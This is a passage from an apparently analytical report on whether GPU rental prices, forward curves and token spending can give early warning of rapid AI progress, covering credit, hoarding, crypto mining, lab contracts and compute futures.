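If lenders became more cautious and financed only 50% of a chip purchase instead of 75%, a start-up with $25 million of its own could buy $50 million of chips instead of $100 million. It might rent the rest, which would push rents up immediately by adding to demand. Rents would also rise many months later, because fewer clusters would have been financed and built. But tight credit can also push rents down, since a start-up that can't raise money can't rent chips, and an indebted owner with idle machines will accept almost any rent that helps cover the next loan payment.

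The cost of unsecured borrowing has risen quickly. In July, unsecured loans to a top neocloud cost about 10% a year. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that by early November, buyers of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds wanted 15% to 16%, although 96% of the company's debt still cost about 7%. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising the cost of funds from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%, and that the neocloud would have to charge 11% more to restore it. If margins keep falling at the same rate as funding costs rise, funds at 15.5% would produce a loss of about 6%, and rents would have to be 25% higher to restore the original margin.

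A neocloud can't simply pass higher interest costs on to its customers. Interest on chips it already owns doesn't change how many chips are on the market, so rents rise only once fewer new clusters open. This delay helps distinguish tighter credit from stronger demand. If credit is the cause, borrowing costs rise first, server orders fall next, and rents rise perhaps two or three quarters after that. Growing demand for AI work can raise rents within weeks, and server orders rise too.

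Lenders also influence which rents go up. Most insist that a neocloud have a five-year contract with a tenant that has a top credit rating, so neoclouds build for those tenants and leave little for anyone who wants a chip for a few months. In July, the few neoclouds still offering one-year terms sometimes demanded full payment in advance. Nishball and colleagues put a one-year rental of a GB300 (a B300 in a larger linked system) at $6.75 an hour and a six-year rental at about $4.00. The one-year rate is 69% higher partly because people expect rents to fall over six years and partly because lenders prefer long contracts.

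In 2026, Nvidia began offering to rent neoclouds' chips at an agreed price if they can't find tenants. With Nvidia's credit rating behind their loans, banks will finance chips for short-term rental. If the programme works, one-year rents should fall towards the long-term rate, and an observer who followed only one-year contracts could mistake the drop for weaker demand.

### Videos, free models and new money

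SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as a major source of demand in early 2026, especially Google's image tool Nano Banana and ByteDance's video model Seedance. Video takes a lot of computation for each dollar customers pay. Some of it is AI labour, as when an advertising agency generates a clip instead of hiring a film crew, but the same chips also generate joke clips that nobody would have paid a person to make. A boom in joke clips would raise chip use much faster than businesses' spending on AI, and would probably keep chips busy in the evenings and at weekends, when people use office software less.

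Open-weight models affect rental prices by changing who supplies the chips. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that the price and occupancy of rented H100s rose after recent open-weight releases. Galaxy has invested in Ornn, which publishes those figures. On OpenRouter, total use grew 125-fold from January 2025 to mid-2026, and the share going to open models rose from 27% to 75%. Use of open models therefore grew about 350-fold and use of closed models about 43-fold.

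Rents can rise when customers switch from closed models to open ones, even if the total amount of AI work stays the same. The work moves from chips that a lab owns or has on a long contract to chips that somebody has to rent now. Suppose labs hold 90% of all chips and the open market has the other 10%. If 2% of the world's AI work moves to the open market, demand there rises by 20%. The labs' chips become less busy, but long contracts keep them from returning to the rental market straight away. If a switch like this is behind a rise in rents, growth at the closed labs should slow in the same weeks.

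Investors' money can also raise rents. At the March 2026 one-year rate of $2.35 an hour, a billion dollars rents about 48,600 H100s for a year. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the causes of that spring's shortage. A rise caused by investment follows funding rounds and mostly affects large training clusters, while revenue from customers doesn't change. Such a rise may still reflect AI progress, because investors may have seen a demonstration that the public hasn't. But they may equally be following other investors, as happened in 2023.

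### Hoarding

A tenant that expects a shortage has a reason to keep chips it isn't using. Suppose a company rents a chip for $2.35 an hour, uses it 12 hours a day, and earns $12 for each hour of use. Giving the chip up overnight saves $28, but if the company can't get one back in the morning, it loses a day's profit of $116. It should keep the chip whenever the chance of not getting one back is above 24%.

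Each tenant who reasons this way leaves fewer chips for everyone else, which raises that chance further. In early 2026, on-demand tenants refused to give up their machines, and labs renewed their leases on old H100s and H200s. Some tenants divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Cloud companies also bought hardware before it got more expensive, which SemiAnalysis calls "self-reinforcing". Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% that spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, so a customer that needed chips for one year had to rent them for three.

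Hoarded chips are rented but do little work. An occupancy index would count them as demand, so it is better to measure how busy the chips are or how much electricity the data centre draws. Hoarding also ends abruptly, which a real increase in the value of AI work would not. Once tenants believe they can get a chip whenever they need one, they have no reason to hold spares, and the spares all reach the market at once. *Startups That Bought Too Many Nvidia Chips May Have to Rent Them* (Palazzolo) describes start-ups in this position, and the surplus of late 2026 may have come partly from tenants releasing their spares.

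### Ethereum

Demand for graphics chips soared twice between 2017 and 2022 because people used them to mine ether, the currency of Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. Miners earned ether when their computers won a race to guess a number, a scheme called proof of work that made it very expensive to falsify the network's records. Specialised chips had taken over Bitcoin mining years earlier, but Ethereum's designers chose a calculation limited by memory speed, and ordinary graphics cards were good at it.

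A miner's income had a simple formula:

income per card = ether paid out × price of ether × (speed of the card / speed of the whole network)

In August 2021 the Ethereum network paid out roughly 13,000 ether a day, and one ether cost about $3,000. Miners together made about 600 trillion guesses a second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a video game card with a list price of $699, made nearly 100 million a second. It earned about $6.50 a day, or 27 cents an hour, enough to cover its list price in three and a half months, before electricity. Few people could buy one at that price, and resellers had been getting more than twice as much that spring.

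No term in the formula depends on how useful the card's calculations are. If ether doubled in price, every card earned twice as much until more miners joined. Adding cards didn't increase the total payout, so the boom's only added output was a more secure network.

The first mining boom came as the price of ether rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to about $1,400 a year later. Ether then lost more than 90% of its value in 2018, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. Even people with access to the company's accounts could not tell how much of the earlier growth had come from miners. In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission complaint that it had failed to disclose mining's contribution to that growth to investors in 2017.

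The second boom left better evidence, because some cards differed in their value to miners but not to other users. At the end of 2020, the data that a miner had to keep in memory grew past four gigabytes, so cards with only that much became useless for mining Ethereum but ran games as well as before. In 2021, Nvidia also began selling versions of its cards that it had limited to about half speed for mining but that were otherwise the same. Any price gap between the two versions reflected only demand from miners. Compute rentals rarely allow such a clean comparison.

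On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, which chooses who confirms transactions from among people who have deposited ether and needs hardly any computation. Miners lost nearly $20 million a day in income, at about $1,500 per ether, and the other currencies they could mine with graphics cards were far too small to replace it. Much of the fall in card prices came earlier, because ether had lost more than half its value that spring and the switch was widely expected. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44% in one quarter that summer.

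OpenAI launched ChatGPT eleven weeks after the switch. Anyone tracking AI through graphics card prices would have seen two huge booms with no matching gain in AI, then a crash just before the technology became famous.

Rents for data-centre accelerators were less exposed to mining. An A100 cost more than ten times as much as an RTX 3080 and mined less than twice as fast, so miners had little reason to want one. At August 2021 prices, it would have earned about 46 cents an hour from mining, well below what AI companies paid to rent it. The owner of a gaming card could always mine instead of renting it out, so mining income set a floor under its rent, but the floor for an A100 was too low to matter. A new scheme that paid for computation would have to pay several dollars an hour to disturb today's indexes.

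### When one product is the takeoff

Coding agents are a single product too, and SemiAnalysis considers them the most visible source of demand in early 2026. It predicted that Claude Code would write more than 20% of all daily commits (saved changes to software projects) by the end of that year. Should someone watching for a takeoff treat this demand as noise, like a craze for video clips?

The work of coding agents clearly counts as AI labour, since companies pay people to write software. SemiAnalysis spends $4 million a year on AI tools, or about $44,000 for each of its roughly 90 employees. The firm says these tools return 5 to 10 times their cost, which would be $220,000 to $440,000 of value per employee, or roughly the work of one extra engineer. It sells research to AI investors and uses these tools more than almost anyone, so the average company surely gets much less.

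A surge of this kind can still be a one-off. If the share of programmers who use an agent goes from 5% to 60%, demand for compute rises twelvefold without the agent getting any better, then stops rising because the market is nearly full. An observer can check for this by splitting demand into number of users and spending per user. If spending per user keeps rising after most programmers have an agent, the agents are probably taking on more of the job.

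Another check is whether demand is spreading across professions. If accountants, lawyers and designers start to spend on AI the way programmers did, and the new spending comes from different companies, then one popular product can't explain the price rise. But dismissing demand for coding as "only one product" until then would mean ignoring the most likely first sign of a takeoff. Writing software is a large part of AI research, so the feedback loop that people worry about could begin with coding agents, long before spending spreads to other professions.

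It makes sense to count compute demand from coding agents as part of the signal and demand from video clips as mostly noise, and to be suspicious of both in the first few months after a launch.

### Price and quantity together

The standard way to tell demand from supply is to look at how much people buy as well as what they pay. If price and quantity both rise, demand has probably gone up. If the price rises and the quantity falls, supply has probably gone down. Rearranging the demand and supply curves from the price equation gives the size of each shift:

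change in ln D = change in ln Q + εd × change in ln P

change in ln S = change in ln Q − εs × change in ln P

Between March and September 2026, the A100's spot price rose by 20%, the number on offer grew by 13%, and the share rented rose from 74% to 90%. Customers were therefore renting 37% more A100s (1.13 × 0.90 / 0.74). A supply shortage can't explain a rise in both price and quantity, so demand rose too, by 43% if its price elasticity is 0.2 and by 65% if it is 1.

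The H100's price increase in early 2026 is harder to classify. Providers had sold out, so the quantity rented was the number of chips in existence, and nobody could see how many more chips customers would have rented. The number of chips probably still grew, but by less than planned. Price and quantity would then both have risen, and the test would indicate demand even if the shortfall in supply caused most of the price increase. When supply grows quickly every month, the useful comparison is with the growth that people expected.

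Comparing chips of different generations narrows the possible explanations further. In the week to 28 November 2026, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 prices also rose. If AI work had lost value that week, all four chips should have become cheaper. A surplus of B300s, such as those that Asian data centres were trying to place in the US, would explain the B300's fall much better.

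The size of the cluster can matter as much as the model of chip. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that same weekend that rents were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 chips and rising for some tightly connected clusters, and that the company's average rent was going up. His company rents out these chips, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) gives no figures from him. If he is right, an index built from small rentals would have fallen while the largest customers paid more. Training needs tight connections between chips, so the split would suggest that labs were investing more heavily in future models while demand for ordinary use softened.

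Comparing rates for different contract lengths helps to distinguish a temporary shortage from a lasting change. According to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200's spot price rose by 28% between May and November 2026, its 12-month rate by 22% and its 24-month rate by 14%. If the 12- and 24-month rates started out equal, the implied price of the longer contract's second year rose by only about 6%. Tenants and providers evidently expected most of the shortage to pass. They probably would not have agreed to these terms if they had thought a takeoff was under way, though they could be wrong.

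### Token prices and total spending

The price of AI output shows whether higher rents reach the customer. Galaxy writes the profit of a company that runs open-weight models as

profit per GPU-hour = token price × tokens per hour × share of time busy − rent

At $0.90 per million tokens and 3.6 million tokens an hour, a fully busy chip brings in $3.24 an hour. With rent at $2.74 an hour, the company breaks even if the chip is busy 85% of the time. If a shortage pushes up the rent, that break-even percentage rises, and the company will try to raise its token price to bring it back down.

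Token prices have fallen while chip rents have risen. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the output price of DeepSeek's main models fell from $2.19 to $0.28 per million tokens, while Ornn's H100 index rose from $2.34 to $2.74. To keep the same profit margin, providers would have needed to sell about nine times as many tokens per chip-hour. Efficiency gains that large can hide almost any change in what customers are willing to pay. From late August to late November 2026, B200 rents rose by 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. Either Anthropic was serving about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour by the end, or it accepted a lower margin.

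Total spending avoids some of this confusion, because efficiency gains lower the price but raise the quantity. When demand for compute has an elasticity of 1, spending on compute equals *D* in the price equation, so growth in spending minus growth in supply gives the change in rent. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) has figures on spending for large models. Paid use, measured in tokens, rose by 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell by 39%. Spending rose by 8%, after rising by 40% the month before. Multiplying 1.79 by 0.61 gives a rise of 9% rather than 8% because the figures are rounded.

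A headline increase of 79% in a month sounds like a takeoff. How much of it was new demand depends on how customers respond to price:

| Elasticity of demand for tokens | Shift in demand that fits the November figures |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | +74% |
| 0.5 | +40% |
| 1 | +9% |
| 1.18 | none |
| 1.5 | −15% |

Galaxy says a 10% price cut raises use by only 0.5% to 0.7%, which corresponds to the top row. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one, which is near the fourth row. The same three numbers are therefore compatible with either a huge jump in demand or none.

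The average price may have fallen without any price cuts. EconoTimes mentions growing use of two models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. If all the additional tokens came from models that cost about a ninth of October's average price, the average would fall by 39% and spending would rise by 9%, even if no model became cheaper and no existing customer changed anything. Small models also need much less computation per token, so 79% more tokens doesn't mean 79% more computation.

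The remaining 8% compounds to a factor of 2.5 over a year, compared with 57 for October's 40%. If the supply of compute triples each year, it grows by 9.6% a month, so growth of 8% should have lowered rents by about 1.5% in November. Instead, neoclouds and other smaller providers charged 4.4% more for an A100 than in October, 6.7% more for an H100 and 10.9% more for a B200. Memory prices probably don't explain the increase, since the spot price of ordinary working memory rose by only 1.7% and that of storage memory fell by 15%.

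October's surge in spending is a better explanation. Companies that had just seen their business grow by 40% would still have been renting more chips in early November. Monthly averages also trail the market. If the B200's price climbed through October, peaked in early November and then fell by 9%, as Ornn's index did, the November average could still be higher than October's. If so, the increase in rents was a delayed effect of an earlier boom, and it should fade in December unless spending picks up. EconoTimes doesn't say which customers the token data cover, so the spending figures may also cover a different part of the market from the rents.

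None of these monthly changes is large for this market. Galaxy puts the average volatility of GPU rents at 130% a year, which implies a typical move of about 38% in a month. The true monthly figure is somewhat lower, because part of the daily movement reverses within days. Even so, rises of 10.9% in a month happen regularly in this market for no important reason.

### Where the tests fail

Several of the causes in this section increase demand. Miners, hoarders and newly funded start-ups raise price and quantity together, just as more valuable AI work would. The price-and-quantity test can rule out a late shipment as the cause of a price rise, but it cannot distinguish a company that rents chips to do an engineer's job from one that hoards them out of fear. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the rental market, such as revenue per user or how busy the chips are.

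The tests also rely on only one thing changing at a time. After the remote-access rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which cut supply there. The region's data centres lost their Chinese tenants, which cut demand. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and some operators tried to sell their chips, as Nanos and colleagues describe. Compute rents in Malaysia could rise or fall as a result, and either change would be weak evidence about any one of the causes.

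Economists deal with this problem by looking for an event that moves only one of the curves. An earthquake that stops chip factories in Taiwan reduces supply without changing what customers want, so the resulting rise in rents measures the elasticity of demand. The remote-access rule's effect in the US comes close to this, because the chips arriving from Asia add to American supply and hardly affect American demand. Someone who counted the chips that moved could use the fall in rents to estimate the elasticity that all these calculations depend on, after subtracting the B300's earlier fall.

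During a takeoff, several influences on rental prices would probably change at once. Customers would want more chips, lenders would finance more purchases, and tenants would hoard the chips they already rented. An alarmed government might also restrict who may rent its country's chips. If enough foreign tenants had to leave, domestic rents could fall in the same month that AI work became more valuable.

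## Compute that never reaches the open market

Owners of AI chips use most of them internally or rent them out under private contracts. Activity on those chips need not affect any published rental price, and the labs with the most capable models use almost no others. How much warning rental prices could give therefore depends on how much compute trades at a public price and on what would lead a lab to use that market.

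### The share with a public price

Nobody has measured the share of compute that never reaches the open market, and even the total value of compute is uncertain. The CFTC cites an estimate by the researcher Federico Bandi that the compute installed at the end of 2025 provides $430 billion to $1.3 trillion of services a year. Spread over the equivalent of 20 million H100s, that is $2.45 to $7.42 per H100 per hour.

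Ownership is easier to estimate. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by their rated speed, and finds that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at 20 million H100 equivalents and estimates that only 12 to 16 million were already running.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share |
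|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 million | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 4.4 million | 22% |

The table's CoreWeave figure is a rough estimate, based on the 850 megawatts of active power reported in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* and the assumption that each megawatt runs as much compute as one of OpenAI's.

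"Everyone else" includes Chinese companies, governments, firms that use their own chips, and smaller neoclouds, many of which also rent on long contracts. If a quarter to a half of this group's chips were available on short terms, those chips would make up 5% to 11% of world compute. Hyperscalers also rent out some chips on demand, which might add a few percentage points. A reasonable guess is that 5% to 15% of AI compute trades at something like a public price, though 2% or 25% is also plausible. The indexes cover less than that because, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, neither Silicon Data nor Ornn has access to the largest companies' contracts.

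The leading labs use far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100 equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.00 million at Meta's lab and 0.62 million at SpaceX's. Together they used 38% of all running compute if the total was 16 million H100 equivalents, or 51% if it was 12 million. The estimates for individual labs are also uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

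OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they have to rent nearly all of their compute. Their combined share of world compute was 15% to 20%, and it is growing. Epoch AI calculates that if their share started at 20% and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### Why labs don't rent by the hour

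A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without having paid to train it. A lab therefore won't put them on a machine whose operator it hasn't vetted, and it won't put its customers' information there either.

Size is another obstacle. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 were searching for as few as 64 H100s. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX covers about 5,000 times as many chips. A lab can't assemble a large training cluster from small lots in different buildings, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

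Labs also need to know that their chips will stay available. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each day of reclaiming any given eight-chip machine. A three-month training run on 10,000 interruptible chips would use 1,250 machines and lose about a dozen of them a day.

Companies that rent out chips also prefer long contracts, because their lenders prefer them. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes these as take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. CoreWeave's average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025, while its backlog of signed business grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion.

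Augment, which comments on private companies' shares, lists OpenAI's commitments as $38 billion to Amazon over seven years, more than $300 billion to Oracle over five, and a reported $250 billion to Microsoft. It argues that labs sign such contracts to avoid the hourly spot price. If that price doubled, OpenAI's bill for this compute would hardly change.

Some of the labs' compute is on kinds of chips that the GPU indexes don't cover. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100 equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana, about 42% of its total compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets the company spread its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so it could meet a sudden need without renting more Nvidia GPUs.

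### What Google pays SpaceX

At the $900 million a month for 110,000 chips that Dwarkesh Patel reports, and with 730 hours in a month, Google's price is

$900,000,000 / (110,000 × 730) = $11.21 per GPU-hour

The fee in SpaceX's regulatory filing was slightly higher, at $920 million a month, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. At that fee, the price is $11.46.

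Patel said this was roughly twice the spot price for the same chips, a mixture of GB200s and GB300s. He doesn't name his source for the spot price. The table compares $11.46 with published prices for similar chips.

| Chip and date | Price per hour | Google's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| B200, SemiAnalysis composite, April 2026 | $3.68 | 3.1 |
| B200, Ornn, April 2026 | $4.95 | 2.3 |
| B200, Digital Citizen, mid-2026 | $5.50–5.80 | 2.0–2.1 |
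| GB300 on a one-year contract, July 2026 | $6.75 | 1.7 |
| B200, four published estimates, early December 2026 | $6.62–8.92 | 1.3–1.7 |

His claim was about right when he made it in July, though it may be a little high, since a GB300 normally costs more than a plain B200.

Public rents then rose, which erased most of the premium. By late November a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour. The price that Google and SpaceX disclosed in June, for chips due at full capacity in October, was much closer to the autumn public price than to the June one. The two companies may have foreseen the shortage, or Google, which called the deal bridge capacity for its business customers, may have paid extra to get a huge block of chips quickly.

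The contract runs to June 2029 and could cost Google over $30 billion, but Rallies' *Google to Pay SpaceX $920M Monthly for 110,000 GPUs* reports that either side may leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google is therefore committed to only about six months at the full fee, or $5.5 billion. Short contracts usually cost more per hour than long ones, so part of the apparent premium for size is probably a premium for flexibility.

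Anthropic's price was much lower. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 chips, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. Many of these chips are older. If they were all H100s, Anthropic would be paying 1.8 times Ornn's late-May price of $2.94. If a third were Blackwell chips worth $5.50 an hour, it would be paying 1.4 times the market price for that mix. Both contracts suggest that labs pay more than the public price, but how much more depends heavily on which chips they get.

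Outsiders know these prices only because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its contracts to investors.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to the amended filing of 10 November 2026 for its share sale, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Not all of it is firm. Conditions or termination rights applied to $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in an earlier version of the filing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

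These commitments can be used to estimate how much compute Anthropic might still have to find at short notice. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of its compute spending at fourfold a year. If that continued, it would spend about $103 billion in the 12 months from October. The $70.7 billion covers just under 70% of this. The percentage is approximate because payments don't match spending exactly, but the remainder is large.

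Anthropic deliberately plans for less compute than it will probably need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows what revenue the compute will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Demand should therefore exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. Anthropic would then need extra chips, and the providers it approached would learn that it was short.

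### A breakthrough inside one lab

Compute rental prices are hardest to use as a signal when a lab's AI speeds up its research before the lab sells anything new. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading lab's compute could run the equivalent of millions of them; leading labs employ thousands. The effect on rental prices depends on whether these AI researchers would need more chips for their experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed. Very small experiments can sometimes predict results at larger scales, but they may be poor predictors for the biggest models.

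At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents, split about evenly between research and serving customers. Suppose a similar lab wants 50% more research compute, or about 436,000 H100 equivalents, and the open market is 10% of 16 million, or 1.6 million.

If compute limits its research, the lab may bid for more. Taking all 436,000 chips from the open market would leave other tenants with 27% fewer. Rents would rise by 37% if those tenants' demand has an elasticity of 1, and by 89% if it is 0.5. In practice the lab would need large, secure clusters, so it would rent from neoclouds and other large providers, and the tenants it displaced would push up public prices. Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. This is only a partial precedent, because customers were paying for much of that growth.

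Rental prices could react within weeks of the lab's decision, because a provider that expects to fill its data center stops offering discounts. Delivery takes longer, as when SpaceX took about four months after disclosing its Google contract to reach the full fee.

Bidding for more compute would probably be a lab's most visible response to a breakthrough, but it goes with a slower takeoff, because a lab desperate for chips is one whose research is held up by a shortage of them. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need compute in proportion to the size of the largest training runs.

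A lab that can't wait for new chips, or doesn't want to be asked why it needs them, could instead divert the 436,000 chips from serving its customers. This also assumes that compute limits research, and that an extra experiment is worth more to the lab than the sales it gives up. Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 on $5.6 billion of compute. A lab would presumably tighten limits for free users first, then for paying ones.

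If every displaced customer rented chips on the open market to run an open-weight model, demand there would rise by 27%. If half went to rival labs with spare capacity, the rise would be 14%. Businesses take time to switch, so rents might not respond until one to six months after the diversion, though nobody has data on this. Queues and usage limits would show the change sooner.

Google could divert chips on a much larger scale. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used less than half of that. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could put their own compute needs first. If DeepMind made the breakthrough, Anthropic might be one of the first outside companies to lose access to Google's chips,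 and it would then have to find chips elsewhere.

A takeoff might also leave rental prices unchanged. The lab might be short of good ideas rather than chips, in which case better AI researchers would get more out of the experiments it could already run. It could also free up chips by dropping its less promising experiments. Planned deliveries would help too, since a lab whose compute quadruples each year gets 12% more every month without signing new contracts.

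Rents would then not reflect the lab's progress until it released a product, and perhaps not for some time afterwards if it served the product from chips it already had. In the feedback model of Chan and colleagues, software quality would double twice in about eight months. Outsiders would need information from inside the lab to notice this.

### When a lab has chips to spare

Labs can also push rents down by renting out their own compute. SpaceX built its Memphis data centres for its own model, Grok, and then rented much of the capacity to competitors. If it had offered all 0.6 million of its H100 equivalents to an open market of 1.6 million, supply would have grown by 38%, and rents would have fallen by 28% at a demand elasticity of 1. An observer might have concluded that AI work was losing value, even though rents had fallen because one lab found a better use for its data centres.

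The actual contracts softened the effect because the chips went straight to Anthropic and Google. But Google's share could return to the market as early as the end of March 2027 if either side gives notice at the start of January.

Take-or-pay contracts could make a fall in rental prices steeper. A lab that doesn't need a chip but must still pay $5.27 an hour for it will sublet it for $2 if nobody offers more.

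An AI breakthrough could also cause such a fall. If OpenAI found a way to serve its customers with half the chips, it could free 436,000 H100 equivalents. It might use them for research, in which case rents wouldn't change. If it sublet them all, the open market's supply would grow by 27% and, assuming the same elasticity, rents would drop by 21%.

### Early, late or never

The public rental price is most likely to give early warning when the new capability is in an open-weight model, because few of the companies that wanted to run it would own large clusters. Rental prices could rise well before the model's work appeared in company accounts or productivity statistics.

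A research push at OpenAI or Anthropic might also affect rental prices before it led to any product, if it needed a lot of extra compute. Both companies rent almost all the compute they use. But an observer would see only higher demand for chips, which a successful funding round can also cause.

If a closed lab sold a much better model from capacity it had already contracted, rental prices would signal it late. Rents would rise only after customers had adopted the model and the lab had run out of chips and had to look for more. By then, the lab's revenue and its customers' experience would have shown much of what the higher rents showed.

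A software breakthrough at a lab with enough chips might not affect rental prices while it was still secret. This is most likely to happen at Google, because it owns the most compute and can move chips between its own products without signing a contract.

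## Forward prices and compute futures

A forward price is the price two parties agree on now for something the seller will deliver later. If a cloud company agrees today to rent out a B200 chip for all of December 2027 at $5 an hour, the forward price is $5 an hour, regardless of what the chip rents for now or that December.

Forward prices could give earlier warning than spot prices. Suppose a lab learns in January that a model due in September will do most of an accountant's job. The lab needs no extra chips until September, so this wouldn't move the on-demand price in January. But if the lab starts signing contracts for the autumn, the forward price for September rises eight months ahead. A partial precedent came in early 2026, when the one-year H100 contract rate climbed while SemiAnalysis' composite index stayed flat.

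For most commodities, the forward price adds little information to the spot price. If a metal costs $100 today and interest is 5%, its one-year forward price can't stay much above $105 plus storage costs, because traders would buy the metal, store it and sell it forward. Their buying raises today's price, so news about next year quickly affects the spot price too. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, and a tenant who signs a long lease early also has to pay for the months before it needs the chip. News about next year's demand can therefore change the forward price of compute while barely changing the spot price.

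### From contract rates to a forward curve

Companies usually rent chips starting now and rarely for a single future month, so Silicon Data calculates forward prices from contracts of different lengths. According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026), Silicon Data launched its forward curve in April 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200. The curve includes term rates, which are the price of locking in a chip today for a set period, and implied forward rates, which are meant to show the on-demand prices the market expects later.

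Suppose a 12-month contract costs $6 an hour and a 24-month contract costs $5. Two years at $5 cost as much as one year at $6 followed by one at $4, so the implied rate for the second year is

2 × $5 − $6 = $4

Signing for 12 months and renewing makes sense for a tenant who expects to pay less than $4 in the second year, while signing for 24 months makes sense for one who expects to pay more. Interest at 10% a year lowers the implied rate slightly, from $4 to $3.90.

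Errors in the quotes matter more. If the 24-month quote were 5% higher, at $5.25, the implied second-year rate would be $4.50, or 12.5% higher. The method also fails if the short and long contracts are for different things. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) collected prices per megawatt of data centre per year. CoreWeave gets about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, and the cloud company IREN gets over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year contracts range from $9.7 million, for IREN's deal with Microsoft, to $18.7 million, for its deal with Nvidia. Combining IREN's three-year price with the Microsoft price implies a rent of minus $5.75 million in years four and five, which makes no sense. Combining it with the Nvidia price implies plus $16.75 million. These contracts are too different to put on one curve, so a publisher has to check that the ones it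 uses are comparable.

### The $3.91 forecast

In November 2025, Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. On 29 November 2026 the index stood at $7.21, 84% above the price the curve had implied.

Much of this was probably a failure to foresee demand. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's chief executive recalls people asking in 2025 why anyone needed a compute price index, since prices would "keep going down forever". Anthropic's revenue accelerated sharply only after November, in the first quarter of 2026.

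The curve may have pointed up, though. TrendForce's article put the B200 at about $2.80 in late 2025. If Silicon Data's index was near that level, $3.91 was a forecast of a 40% rise, which was the right direction but the wrong size. This is only a possibility, because price levels differ so much between publishers.

Part of the 84% may also come from comparing one-year contracts with on-demand rentals, since providers give discounts to tenants who commit to a year. In October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' price range for the H100 was $2.60 on demand and $1.70 on a one-year contract, a ratio of 1.53. If the B200 had the same ratio and the curve didn't adjust for it, the forecast would have been too low by that factor even with perfect foresight, and the gap left to explain would shrink from 84% to 21%. Silicon Data presents its forward rates as estimates of on-demand prices, so its model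 may already correct for some of the discount.

It is also only one forecast, in a very volatile market. Suppose $3.91 was an unbiased estimate of the average of all possible prices, and the logarithm of the price was normally distributed. The chance of a price at least 84% above the forecast would be about 1% with annual volatility of 30%, 9% with 60%, and 13% with Galaxy's estimate of 130%. No level of volatility would raise the chance above about 13%. A miss this large is unusual for an unbiased forecast, but a single miss can't show that the forecast was biased.

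Nobody outside the company could have acted on the forecast, because Silicon Data didn't launch the curve until five months later. By then the curve had changed. SiliconANGLE reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were so anxious to secure chips. This premium wasn't an early warning of the shortage, since the B200's spot price had already begun to rise that spring, but it did come before the further rise to December's prices.

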